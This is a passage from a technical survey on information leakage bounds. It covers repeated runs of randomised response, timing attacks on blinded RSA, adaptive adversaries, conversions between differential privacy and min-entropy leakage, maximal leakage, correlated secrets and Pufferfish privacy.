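With an even prior, the average leakage at the cut is 0.54 bits under Cachin's definition. If a relay beyond the cut forwards the same message whether it receives message 1 or 2, the result is randomised response, which leaks 0.585 bits. An observer beyond the cut therefore appears to learn more than someone watching the cut.

Under Smith's definition, the leakage is 0.585 bits at both points, and by the cascade theorem it cannot rise beyond the cut. The network result also holds for mutual information and for the version of Ando and Guttman's measure that takes the worst observation instead of the average.

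An analyst can therefore bound the leakage to everyone beyond a cut by adding the min-capacities of the messages that cross it, provided each min-capacity accounts for the earlier messages. The analyst must also account for the messages' timing and order. Ando and Guttman assume that the system has well-defined probabilities and leave aside how to model the scheduler that picks the next event. A scheduler whose choices depend on the secret could reveal it through the order in which messages arrive, even if their contents reveal nothing.

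## Leakage from many runs of the same channel

The sum of min-capacities is a valid bound on the leakage from independent releases about one secret, but it grows by the same amount with every run of a channel. If a respondent answers a question 100 times by randomised response, the sum is 58.5 bits, even though her secret is a single bit. Much tighter bounds exist when every run uses the same channel and the same secret, with fresh randomness each time.

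### The counting bound

Suppose the channel C runs n times on the secret x, and output y appears nᵧ times. Since the runs are independent, the probability of the exact sequence of outputs is

Πᵧ C(x, y)^(nᵧ).

The order of the outputs does not matter in this expression. The reports "yes, yes, no" and "no, yes, yes" are equally likely under any given secret, so they support the same guess. An adversary who records only how many times each output occurs can therefore guess the secret as well as one who records the whole sequence.

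When the channel has two possible outputs, the number of "yes" reports in n runs can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of a sum with one column maximum for each distinguishable observation. No maximum exceeds 1, so the n runs can leak at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

With m possible outputs, each total lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ combinations of totals and the bound is m log₂(n + 1). This is a little loose because it counts combinations whose totals don't add up to n. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, note that the exact number of combinations is the number of ways to choose m − 1 items from n + m − 1. For 100 runs with three outputs, there are 5,151 combinations, which gives a bound of 12.3 bits, compared with 20.0 bits from the simpler formula.

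In randomised response with an even prior, the adversary's best guess is the majority answer. A second report does not improve the guess, as the previous section explained. A third raises the chance of a correct guess from 75% to 84.4%, because the second and third reports together can outvote the first. A fourth does not raise it further, because it can at most tie the vote.

| Runs | Exact leakage (bits) | Sum of min-capacities | Counting bound | Most that any two-output channel can leak |
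|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 1.170 | 1.585 | 1.322 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 1.755 | 2 | 1.531 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 5.850 | 3.459 | 2.220 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 58.5 | 6.66 | 3.72 |

The counting bound is lower than the sum from the fourth run onward. Both are too high here because neither accounts for the secret having only two values.

Mutual information rises with every run, from 0.189 bits after one run to 0.332 after two and 0.446 after three. A second report that matches the first raises the adversary's confidence in the best guess from 75% to 90%.

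The last column of the table is lower than the counting bound because the counting bound treats every total as if some secret made it certain. No secret can make a total of exactly 50 "yes" reports out of 100 certain. If each report is "yes" with probability p, a total of k is most likely when p = k/n. Adding up these highest probabilities gives

Σₖ B(n, k) · (k/n)ᵏ · (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and 0⁰ counts as 1. The logarithm of this sum is the largest possible leakage. A channel reaches it if it has n + 1 secrets, with probabilities of "yes" equal to 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. For large n the sum is about √(πn/2), so the bound grows only half as fast as log₂(n + 1). Smith and Smith (2017), in *Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs*, address this problem of finding tight limits for repeated runs.

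### Timing attacks on blinded cryptography

Much of the interest in repeated runs comes from timing attacks. RSA, a widely used public-key system, decrypts a message by raising it to a secret exponent. A simple implementation goes through the exponent's bits one at a time, squaring for each bit and multiplying once more if the bit is 1, so the running time depends on the key. In the 1990s, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can recover the key by timing many decryptions of known messages and comparing the times.

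Blinding, an early countermeasure, has the device perform the exponentiation on a random message unknown to the attacker and then correct the result. Each timing is therefore an independent run of the same channel from the key to the running time, whatever message the attacker submitted. A designer can add bucketing, which delays each answer so that the total time is one of a few fixed values. Using fewer buckets reduces the number of possible outputs but lengthens the delays.

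In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) bound the min-entropy leakage from timing attacks on blinded systems. With two buckets and a million timings, the counting argument shows that the attacker learns at most log₂ 1,000,001, or 19.9 bits, and the tighter formula lowers this to 10.3 bits. The sum of the individual runs' capacities could be as high as a million bits.

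Köpf and Smith also prove that a semantically secure public-key system remains so under timing attacks if the implementation uses both blinding and bucketing. Semantic security means that an efficient attacker learns essentially nothing about a message from its encryption. The counting bound suggests why the result holds. With a fixed number of buckets, the number of possible timing summaries grows only as a power of the number of timings. An attacker without any timings could therefore guess the right summary with non-negligible probability, so timings cannot give efficient attacks a good chance of success if their chance without timings is negligible.

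That result is asymptotic, but a real key has a fixed size. With five buckets and a million timings, the counting bound is 75 bits and the tight bound is about 38. Standard estimates give a 1,024-bit RSA key only about 80 bits of security, because factoring is much faster than trying every key, so either bound should be compared with 80 bits rather than 1,024. If an attacker could make full use of 38 bits of leakage, about 42 bits of security would remain, which ordinary computers could break. The bound does not rule out such an attack, though it does not show that one exists.

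Boreale and colleagues consider blinding without bucketing. They assume that, for any given message, the running time depends only on how many bits of the exponent are 1. A 1,024-bit exponent can have between 0 and 1,024 such bits, so the system is a cascade whose first stage has 1,025 possible outputs. It can leak at most log₂ 1,025 (about 10.001) bits, however many timings the attacker collects. They conclude that blinding alone appears satisfactory against an attacker with one guess.

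Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, conclude instead that blinding slows the leakage but the attacker eventually obtains all the information. Both conclusions can be correct because they concern different channels. If two keys with the same number of 1s have slightly different timing distributions, enough observations will separate them, and the limit of 10 bits no longer applies. The assumption about running time therefore matters more than the formula, and real arithmetic routines can easily violate it, for example by performing an extra step when an intermediate result is too large.

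Most cryptographic software aims to remove the timing dependence. In *SoK*, Brumley (2026) describes constant-time programming as the primary defence against timing attacks, but says that academia and industry define "constant time" differently. Brumley also found a leak in the code that loads private keys, which constant-time models usually don't cover, and confirmed it in the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and BoringSSL.

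### The limit after many runs

The counting bound keeps growing as the number of runs increases, but the true leakage levels off. Boreale and colleagues prove that an attacker with unlimited runs learns which row of the channel table produced the outputs. This identifies the secret unless several secrets have identical rows, in which case the attacker can only guess the most likely of them. If all secrets are equally likely, the leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of different rows.

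How quickly this happens depends on how similar the rows are. The Chernoff information between two output distributions P and Q is

−min log₂ Σᵧ P(y)^λ · Q(y)^(1−λ), with the minimum over λ from 0 to 1.

The Chernoff information is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they overlap less. In randomised response, the sum is smallest at λ = 1/2, by symmetry, where it equals 2 · √(3/4 · 1/4), or about 0.866, so the Chernoff information is 0.208 bits. Over a long series, each run multiplies the chance of a wrong guess by about 0.866. That chance is 4.9% after 10 runs, 0.9% after 20 and about 1 in 23 million after 100.

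Wu, Wagner and colleagues proved that several leakage measures approach their limits exponentially fast, all with the same exponent (*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures*, 2024). Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon extended the result to a general class of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and g-leakage (*The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*). If Lₙ is the leakage after n runs and L is its limit, the gap L − Lₙ shrinks roughly as 2^(−nc), where c is the smallest Chernoff information between any two different rows. This rate is exact for mutual information and min-entropy leakage. For g-leakage in general, the theorem guarantees only that the gap shrinks at least this fast, because some gain functions may not depend on telling the two closest rows apart.

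Differential privacy is outside this class because the adversary's uncertainty about the secret does not limit the privacy loss. After 100 runs of randomised response, ε is 109.9 and still rising, although the adversary has almost nothing left to learn about the respondent's bit.

The theorem concerns average leakage, which never falls as runs are added. A particular series of outputs can still leave the adversary less certain than they were after fewer runs, for example when a second report from randomised response contradicts the first.

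The closest pair of rows can also mislead about the risk. Boreale and colleagues describe a system with four secrets, two of which each have a probability of almost 1/2. Each run has an even chance of producing an output that separates these two, so 20 runs are nearly always enough. A third secret has a probability of one in a billion, and its row differs from a likely secret's row by only 0.00001 in two entries. Reliably telling it apart from that likely secret would take around 100 billion runs. The theorem's rate describes this last improvement, which hardly matters because the third secret is so unlikely.

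To know when a secret becomes unsafe, a designer needs the attacker's error after a specific number of runs. Boreale and colleagues analyse Crowds, the anonymity protocol from the previous section, in a network of 20 honest users. Whenever the attacker detects someone in a run, that person is the true sender with probability 0.468, and each other user is the sender with probability 0.028. By counting totals, they calculate that the attacker's error is at most 1% after 1,000 runs. A bound based on the overlap between rows shows that 23 runs are enough to reach the same limit if all users are equally likely to be the sender. Crowds normally avoids repeated runs because they help the attacker identify the sender.

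### Adversaries who choose their queries

An adversary may be able to choose among several channels, such as different questions to a database, and use each answer to choose the next one. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* compares this adversary with one who fixes the whole list of queries in advance. The paper assumes that the system keeps no state, so each answer depends only on the secret, the query and fresh randomness.

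Adaptivity can save a great many queries. In one of their examples, a secret bit is written on a piece of paper in one of N envelopes, and every other envelope contains the number of the right one. An adaptive adversary needs to open at most two. With 100 envelopes, a fixed plan has to include all 100 to be sure of finding the bit. (Boreale and Pampaloni give N − 1, but the bit could be in the last envelope.)

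They also prove a limit on this advantage. If an adaptive plan makes at most l queries and uses h different ones, a fixed plan that makes each of the h queries l times leaks at least as much. The fixed plan includes every query the adaptive adversary could make, as many times as she could make it, and the order of independent answers does not matter. If the answers contain no noise, making each query once is enough. With no limit on the number of queries, adaptive and fixed plans have the same maximum leakage.

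The theorem uses the probability of a wrong guess instead of min-entropy, because min-entropy does not meet the theorem's conditions. The comparison also holds for min-entropy leakage, since a plan with a lower probability of error has higher min-entropy leakage.

Another of their examples is a hospital table of ten patients. An attacker wants to find John Doe's row and can ask for his ZIP code, age and discharge date. An adaptive plan with two queries gives 2.45 bits of mutual information, and a fixed plan with all three gives 2.92. A fixed plan that asks only for ZIP code and age also gives 2.92 bits, so adaptivity has no advantage in this table. Either fixed plan raises the chance of picking the right row from 10% to 80%.

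In a second version, the hospital adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to each reported age. The noise reduces the leakage from the two-query adaptive plan to 2.31 bits. But different ages still have different output distributions, so an attacker who can repeat the question will eventually remove the noise and again have an 80% chance of success.

Combining the theorem with the counting bound gives a limit for adaptive adversaries. If each of h queries has m possible answers, l rounds can leak at most h(m − 1) log₂(l + 1) bits. For three yes-or-no questions and 100 rounds, this limit is 20 bits, while adding up the capacities gives up to 100.

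The limit is useful only when h is small. It does not help with the ten comparisons from the first section, because each uses a different threshold and so is a different channel. A timing attack without blinding has the same problem, since each message the attacker submits is a separate query and there are astronomically many. Blinding reduces them to one, but the slow growth in the counting bound does not apply to a system that has only bucketing, which leaves the number of queries unchanged.

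Calculating the best attack exactly is practical for small tables, where an analyst can work backwards from the last query. For a system described by a logical formula, Boreale and Pampaloni prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any single query leaks anything about a one-bit secret.

### Large and small secrets

Logarithmic growth protects a secret only if the secret is much larger than the bound. A million timings of the two-bucket device can raise the chance of guessing the secret by a factor of at most about 1,254. That increase is negligible for a random 1,024-bit string that an attacker can only guess. If the same device protected a four-digit PIN, the chance could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8.

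For a one-bit secret, the counting bound is already above 1 bit after two runs and gives no protection at all. A useful bound then has to start from how little each run reveals. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing leaks from language-model caches, takes this approach. Let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows of the channel. Each run then behaves as if, with probability 1 − δ, the output came from a distribution that does not depend on the secret. Randomised response has δ = 1/2, which is the probability that the respondent's first toss tells her to answer truthfully. After R independent runs, the mutual information is at most

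(1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ) × the initial uncertainty.

With δ = 0.001 and an even prior, this is 0.095 bits after 100 runs and 0.632 bits after 1,000.

This bound grows almost linearly at first, and some channels do leak that quickly. Suppose a system reveals the bit outright with probability 0.001 in each run and otherwise outputs nothing. After 100 runs, an adversary guesses correctly 54.8% of the time. A survey whose reports are true 50.05% of the time also has δ = 0.001, but 100 reports raise the adversary's success rate only to about 50.4%, because the true and false reports mostly cancel out.

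Capping the number of runs therefore affects the two cases differently. For a large key behind a two-output channel, reducing the cap from a million runs to 1,000 lowers the counting bound only from 19.9 to 10.0 bits. For a one-bit secret that each run reveals with probability 0.001, reducing the cap from 1,000 runs to 100 lowers the chance that the adversary sees the secret from 63% to under 10%.

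## Converting between differential privacy and min-entropy leakage

A hospital that publishes statistics under ε-differential privacy may also want to know how much those statistics help someone guess its records. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits min-entropy leakage to an amount that depends on ε and the size of the database. However, low min-entropy leakage does not imply differential privacy, because a system can leak almost nothing on average and still have an infinite ε.

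### The conversion bound

Suppose a database holds one value for each of u people, and each value is one of v possibilities, which may include "not in the database". Neighbouring databases differ in one person's value. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, prove that if an algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy, then for every prior

min-entropy leakage ≤ u · log₂( v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

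For one run of randomised response, u = 1, v = 2 and e^ε = 3. The bound is log₂(6/4), or 0.585 bits, which is exactly what the run leaks with a uniform prior.

The proof depends on counting databases. Take one column of the channel table and let m be its largest entry, which belongs to some database x. If another database differs from x in d people's values, its entry in that column is at least m · e^(−dε), because each change of one value alters the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. There are B(u, d) · (v − 1)ᵈ such databases, where B(u, d) is the number of ways to choose d people from u. Adding up the whole column gives

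column total ≥ m · Σ_d B(u, d) · (v − 1)ᵈ · e^(−dε) = m · (1 + (v − 1)e^(−ε))ᵘ.

Now add over all the columns. The column totals sum to vᵘ, because the table has vᵘ rows and each row sums to 1. The sum of the column maxima is therefore at most

( v / (1 + (v − 1)e^(−ε)) )ᵘ.

The logarithm of the sum of the maxima is the min-capacity, so taking logarithms gives the bound. (The original proof first rearranges the table so that all the column maxima are equal.)

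No smaller bound holds for every algorithm with the same u, v and ε. The worst case is a version of randomised response with v possible answers. Each person reports her true value with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. Each person's value is a separate secret, so the min-capacities add up to exactly u times the min-capacity for one person.

Barthe and Köpf (2011) studied the same question independently in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They used coding theory to derive upper bounds that depend on ε and the number of possible databases. They also constructed differentially private algorithms whose leakage grows with that number, so no bound can depend on ε alone. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, shows that these algorithms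 leak as much as the formula above allows when v = 2. Barthe and Köpf's upper bound was slightly too high in general.

### Three runs of randomised response

Since k runs satisfy kε-differential privacy, replacing ε with kε in the formula gives a bound for the whole series.

| Runs | Total ε | Converted bound (bits) | Sum of min-capacities (bits) | Exact leakage, even prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
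| 1 | 1.099 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 2.197 | 0.848 | 1.170 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 3.296 | 0.948 | 1.755 | 0.755 |

The converted bound never exceeds 1 bit, the size of the secret, because the fraction inside the logarithm approaches v as kε grows. For a database of u people, the bound levels off at u · log₂ v bits.

The total ε keeps growing because each further "yes" triples the odds in favour of "yes", however sure the adversary already is. If the odds go from 1,000 to 1 to 3,000 to 1, the privacy loss rises by the usual 1.099, but the chance of a correct guess rises only from 99.90% to 99.97%. Leakage depends on that chance, which cannot exceed 100%.

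The converted bound is still higher than the exact leakage because it treats every series of reports as if it were as revealing as the most revealing one. When all three reports match, an adversary with an even prior guesses correctly with probability 27/28, or 96.4%, which gives the bound of log₂(2 · 27/28) = 0.948 bits. But all three match only 44% of the time. The rest of the time they split two to one, and the best guess is right 75% of the time. The average is 84.4%, which gives the exact leakage of 0.755 bits.

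Some of this gap comes from adding the ε values before converting. A total ε of 3.296 also allows a single randomised response that is true with probability 27/28, which reveals more than three runs with ε = ln 3 each. For a one-bit secret, the simulation argument of Kairouz and colleagues shows that any three algorithms with ε = ln 3 and independent randomness reveal no more than three runs of randomised response with the same ε, which tightens the bound on their combined leakage to 0.755 bits.

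### One person's record or the whole database

The formula bounds what an adversary can learn about everyone's data at once, so the bound grows in proportion to u. For 100 people with v = 2 and ε = 5, it is 99.03 bits out of a possible 100. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, point out that an adversary could then guess the entire database correctly more than half the time, and they call these parameters unsafe.

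As in the earlier password example, a large total does not always mean danger. For a million people with v = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 70,000 bits, but an adversary who learned this much would still have only about a 2^(−930,000) chance of guessing the whole database. Useful statistics must reveal something about the population, and a survey of more people can reveal more.

Differential privacy is mainly meant to protect each person's record. To bound the leakage about one person, suppose the adversary already knows everyone else's values. The v databases that remain possible are all neighbours of one another, so the formula applies with u = 1:

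leakage about one person ≤ log₂( v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

With v = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 bits, regardless of how many people the database covers. Earlier work used the simpler bound log₂ e^ε. For a medical database in which each person is affected, unaffected or absent, with ε = 1.35, the simpler bound is 1.95 bits, which is more than the 1.585 bits needed to record a person's status. The newer bound is 0.98 bits.

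The bound for one person can fail if the adversary does not already know the other records and they are correlated with hers. Suppose three siblings either all have an inherited condition or all lack it, and each answers once by randomised response. The guarantee for a change to one record is still ε = ln 3, which gives a bound of 0.585 bits. But the three answers together leak 0.755 bits about whether the siblings have the condition. A curator who knows about the correlation can treat the siblings as one unit with a total ε of 3 ln 3, which raises the bound to 0.948 bits.

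The whole-database bound can also be far too high when the output has few possible values. A query about 100 people that can only return "yes" or "no" leaks at most 1 bit, but the general formula with v = 2 and ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 7 bits. Alvim and colleagues give a tighter formula for algorithms with a limited number of outputs.

### Rare disclosure

Suppose a system holds one person's secret bit. In each run it publishes the bit with probability 10⁻⁶ and otherwise outputs nothing. The two outputs that reveal the bit each have a column maximum of 10⁻⁶, and the empty output has a column maximum of 1 − 10⁻⁶ because its probability is the same for either secret. These maxima sum to 1.000001, so the min-capacity is log₂(1.000001), or about 0.0000014 bits.

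This system does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. It outputs "yes" with probability 10⁻⁶ if the secret is "yes" and with probability 0 if the secret is "no", so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. Min-entropy leakage averages over outputs, so this rare output adds almost nothing to it.

An output can make ε very large without revealing the secret. Alvim and colleagues describe a channel in which most secrets produce every output with equal probability, but one secret produces the first output with a much lower probability, β. As β approaches 0, the first output nearly rules that secret out, and ε grows without limit. But if the adversary already considers that secret very unlikely, the leakage is close to zero for any β.

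The additive allowance in (ε, δ)-differential privacy admits rare disclosure. In the formal definition, which Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, also use, the condition for the output "yes" becomes

10⁻⁶ ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

A value of δ that is safe for one person may not be safe for a large database. A system that publishes each person's full record with probability 10⁻⁶ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy whenever δ is at least 10⁻⁶, even with ε = 0. In a database of 100 million people, this system reveals about 100 records in each run.

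A cap on leakage does limit δ, even though it does not limit ε. For any two secrets, the sum of the larger entries in each column is 1 plus the smallest δ that is valid for that pair at ε = 0. This sum cannot exceed the sum of the column maxima over all secrets. A channel with a min-capacity of c bits therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and

δ = 2ᶜ − 1.

The formula gives exactly 10⁻⁶ for the rare-disclosure system. For randomised response it gives 0.5, which is valid but far too large to be useful. For a channel with a min-capacity of 1 bit or more, it guarantees no protection.

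For a one-bit secret, a curator can also convert an (ε, δ) guarantee into a leakage bound. A rule that Ünsal and Önen list turns the guarantee into one with ε = 0 and a larger allowance:

δ′ = 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The leakage is then at most log₂(1 + δ′). With ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, δ′ is 0.5 and the bound is again 0.585 bits.

Rare disclosure leaks very little only if the secret has few possible values. If the same system held a random 64-bit key, its min-capacity would be about 44 bits. An adversary's chance of guessing the key would rise by a factor of about 2⁴⁴, from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about one in a million, though the attack would still nearly always fail.

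### Maximal leakage

Maximal leakage, introduced in the section on combined channels, has features of both approaches. It averages over outputs, like min-entropy leakage, but assumes much less about the adversary. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) lets the adversary try to guess any fact that depends on the secret, and defines maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing correctly. This equals the min-capacity when every secret is possible.

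The definition explains why one run of randomised response counts as 0.585 bits even when "yes" has a prior of 0.8 and the min-entropy leakage is zero. Suppose "yes" means that the respondent takes one of four equally common drugs, and the adversary wants to know which, if any. Each drug has a probability of 0.2, and so does "none". Before the report, any guess has a 20% chance of being right. After a "yes", the adversary guesses one of the drugs, and after a "no", guesses "none". This raises the chance of success to 0.2 · 3/4 + 0.2 · 3/4, or 30%, which is an increase by a factor of 1.5.

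Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage stays the same even if the adversary chooses which fact to guess after seeing the output. If maximal leakage is L bits, the adversary's chance of success can rise by at most 1 − 2^(−L) in absolute terms. For randomised response this limit is about 33 percentage points, and the actual rise under an even prior is 25 percentage points.

Maximal leakage composes by the same addition rule as min-capacity, including for adaptive queries. The proof in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses the fact that the prior affects maximal leakage only by determining which secrets are possible. The first answer may change the adversary's beliefs or rule out some secrets, but it can't make an impossible secret possible, so the limit on what the second answer leaks still holds.

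*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) recommends maximal leakage for analysts who test a series of hypotheses on the same dataset, partly because it is less restrictive than differential privacy. Wu and colleagues call the addition rule a "weak" composition theorem because they also have a "strong" one about the limit after many runs.

If every pair of secrets counts as neighbours and all the measures use the same units, maximal leakage is at most ε and at least the mutual information. Mutual information can be smaller than maximal leakage by any factor. For a survey whose reports are true 50.05% of the time, it is about 2,000 times smaller.

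Maximal leakage can be the same for a channel that always reveals a little and one that occasionally reveals everything. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two channels with three equally likely secrets, A, B and C. The first channel reports the true secret with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. In the second, A always produces output 1, B produces output 1 or 2 with equal probability, and C produces output 2 or 3 with equal probability. Both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but output 3 of the second channel proves that the secret is C.

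Their alternative, pointwise maximal leakage, gives each output y its own value:

log₂ maxₓ ( probability of x after seeing y / prior probability of x ).

In the first channel every output has a value of 1 bit. In the second, output 3 has a value of 1.585 bits and occurs one time in six. A designer can require the value to stay below a limit for all outputs, or with probability at least 1 − δ. The probabilistic guarantee can fail after further processing, because merging a rare, very revealing output with a common one might produce an output that exceeds the limit with probability greater than δ. Saeidian and colleagues define a stricter version that avoids this problem.

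The table compares the measures for one run of each mechanism, when the adversary believes the secret bit is "yes" with probability 0.8.

| Measure | Question it answers | Randomised response | One-in-a-million disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | How much can one person's data change the probability of any output? | 1.099 | Infinite |
| Min-entropy leakage | How much does the output help this adversary guess the whole secret? | 0 bits | 0.0000004 bits |
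| Maximal leakage | How much can the output help, on average, with guessing any fact about the secret? | 0.585 bits | 0.0000014 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst output | How much can a single output help with guessing any fact about the secret? | 1.10 bits | 2.32 bits |

Alvim and colleagues suggest that differential privacy reflects the position of an individual, for whom one breach may be disastrous. They think an average measure may suit a company better, since it can usually spread the losses from occasional incidents. That reasoning works for a company's own secrets but is weaker when the company holds other people's records, because a person whose record leaks cannot spread the harm in the same way.

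## Dependence between components, and why the sum can fail

Two components can each leak nothing about a secret and still reveal all of it together. The simplest example uses a one-time pad, an encryption method that combines a message with a random string of the same length. Suppose one component publishes a random string R and another publishes S ⊕ R, where S is the secret. Exclusive-or (⊕) gives 0 wherever two strings have the same bit and 1 wherever they differ. Each output on its own is uniformly random, whatever the secret is. But anyone who sees both can compute R ⊕ (S ⊕ R) = S.

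For a random 64-bit secret, the two min-entropy leakages add up to 0 bits, but the pair leaks all 64. The sums for min-capacity and mutual information fail in the same way. The two values of ε also add up to 0, but the pair does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

### The assumption that fails

For a one-bit secret, the table compares the actual probability of each pair of outputs with the product of the two outputs' separate probabilities.

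| Outputs (R, S ⊕ R) | Probability if S = 0 | Probability if S = 1 | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The addition rules for independent channels assume that, for each secret, the joint probability of the components' outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Here that assumption fails for every secret because both components use the same R. This differs from the skewed-prior case, where min-entropy leakages fail to add up even though the channels are independent.

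Checking the outputs for correlation would not reveal the problem. If the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four output pairs occur equally often, so the outputs appear independent to anyone who doesn't know the secret. Conversely, Kawamoto and colleagues note that two outputs may be correlated overall and still meet their condition, which concerns only how the outputs relate when the inputs are fixed.

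A programming mistake can create the same dependence. In the example of the employer who receives regular counts of prenatal care, Steinke suggests adding independent noise to each count. With Laplace noise and ε = 0.1 for each count, the noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 20, which hides one new employee. If the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed each day, both counts contain the same noise, and subtracting one count from the other gives the exact change.

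### Fresh randomness and conditional bounds

The proof of basic composition needs a bound on the second output that holds after the observer has seen the first. For any two outputs,

P[y₁, y₂ | x] = P[y₁ | x] · P[y₂ | x, y₁].

If moving between neighbouring datasets multiplies the first factor by at most e^(ε₁), and the second by at most e^(ε₂) for every possible y₁, then it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The one-time pad fails the second condition because, once the observer knows that R = 0, the second output is the secret.

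Algorithms usually meet this requirement by using fresh randomness. If the second algorithm generates its own random bits, the first output may influence which query comes next, but it reveals nothing about the noise in the next answer. In their proof for interactive systems, Vadhan and Wang give each system its own coin tosses, which lets them treat the adversary and one system as a single larger adversary interacting with the other system.

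Dependence can also make the total smaller than the sum. Suppose a respondent answers once by randomised response and later repeats the same report without tossing the coin again. The second output depends completely on the first, so it gives the observer no new information. The total ε stays at ln 3, whereas two independent runs would give 2 ln 3.

### Measuring the dependence

Desfontaines, in *Composition*, a section of his thesis, measures how much the first output changes the privacy loss from the second. The total loss from two outputs is

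loss from y₁ + loss from y₂ alone + D,

where D is the loss from y₂ for someone who already knows y₁, minus the loss from y₂ alone. For the one-time pad, D is infinite. For a repeated report of "yes" in randomised response, D is −ln 3, which cancels the second charge.

Desfontaines uses this to study exact counts, whose only protection is that the attacker doesn't know everyone's data. Suppose a curator publishes how many people voted yes and how many people other than Alice voted yes. Either count can be private on its own if the attacker is unsure how the others voted, but the difference between them is Alice's vote. Desfontaines proves that if D is at most ε_D, apart from a small allowance δ_D, the pair has a total ε of ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_D and a total δ of δ₁ + δ₂ + δ_D.

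This repair requires an assumption about the data. One of Desfontaines's examples is an online service that publishes a daily count of users who tried a feature. If each person's behaviour is independent from day to day, D is zero. Otherwise, the service has to bound the correlation between days, and a user with regular habits may violate that bound. Desfontaines suggests that a curator who finds such assumptions too brittle can also add a little noise, which makes the counts inexact but gives a weaker guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows.

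### Related secrets

As with the three siblings in the previous section, a valid ε for one record can understate what a release reveals about a fact that affects several records, even with fresh randomness. Suppose a clinic publishes its number of infected patients under differential privacy with ε = 0.5, where neighbouring datasets differ in one person's result. An adversary knows that either all or none of a household of four are infected, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they all are.

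Four records depend on this fact, so under group privacy the guarantee for changing all four has ε = 4 × 0.5 = 2. The release can multiply the odds by at most e², or 7.39, which would raise the probability from 10% to 45%. If only one record depended on the fact, the odds could rise by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, and the probability could reach 15.5%.

The household's bound also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues restate group privacy for datasets that differ by adding or removing records. Under that definition, changing one person's value takes two steps, removing the old record and adding the new one, so the general bound for the household is ε = 4. For a simple count, the smaller bound of ε = 2 still holds, because changing four results alters the count by at most 4.

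Privacy loss also adds up across repeated measurements of one person. If a database stores a patient's blood sugar as 30 daily records, and a release has ε = 0.1 for each record, the guarantee for a condition that affects all 30 records is ε = 3. The release can then change an observer's odds that the patient has the condition by a factor of up to about 20.

The clinic can protect the household by lowering ε to 0.125 for each person, which gives ε = 0.5 for the four together. With Laplace noise, the standard deviation of the error rises from 2.8 to 11.3 people. A large clinic can tolerate this error, but an infection can spread beyond a household. Treating a city of 100,000 people as one group with ε = 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 283,000, more than the city's population.

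Whether this counts as a failure of differential privacy depends on what the guarantee is for. The guarantee still limits how much the release depends on one person's record. If Alice withheld her record, her relatives' results would reveal nearly as much about her, and no rule about her record alone can prevent that. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing releases with and without one person's record may not be meaningful for contagious diseases, because removing Alice's record doesn't remove her effect on the people she infected. This objection is persuasive when the harm comes from an adversary learning a fact about her, regardless of whose record revealed it.

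### Pufferfish privacy

Pufferfish privacy addresses correlation directly. The curator lists pairs of statements to protect, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer", and a set of priors that describe how the data might be distributed. An algorithm M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair (s₁, s₂), every prior θ under which both are possible, and every output y,

P[M outputs y | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M outputs y | s₂, θ].

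These probabilities include both the uncertainty about the data and the algorithm's randomness. Seeing the output therefore changes the odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε, even if many records are correlated with them.

The uncertainty about the data can hide a secret in one release and then fail to hide it in the next. Bai and colleagues give an example with a database of at least three bits. The curator wants to protect each bit, and the only prior treats all of them as independent fair coin tosses. For three bits, the algorithm chooses at random between two outputs:

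- the pair x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₁ ⊕ x₃
- the single value x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃.

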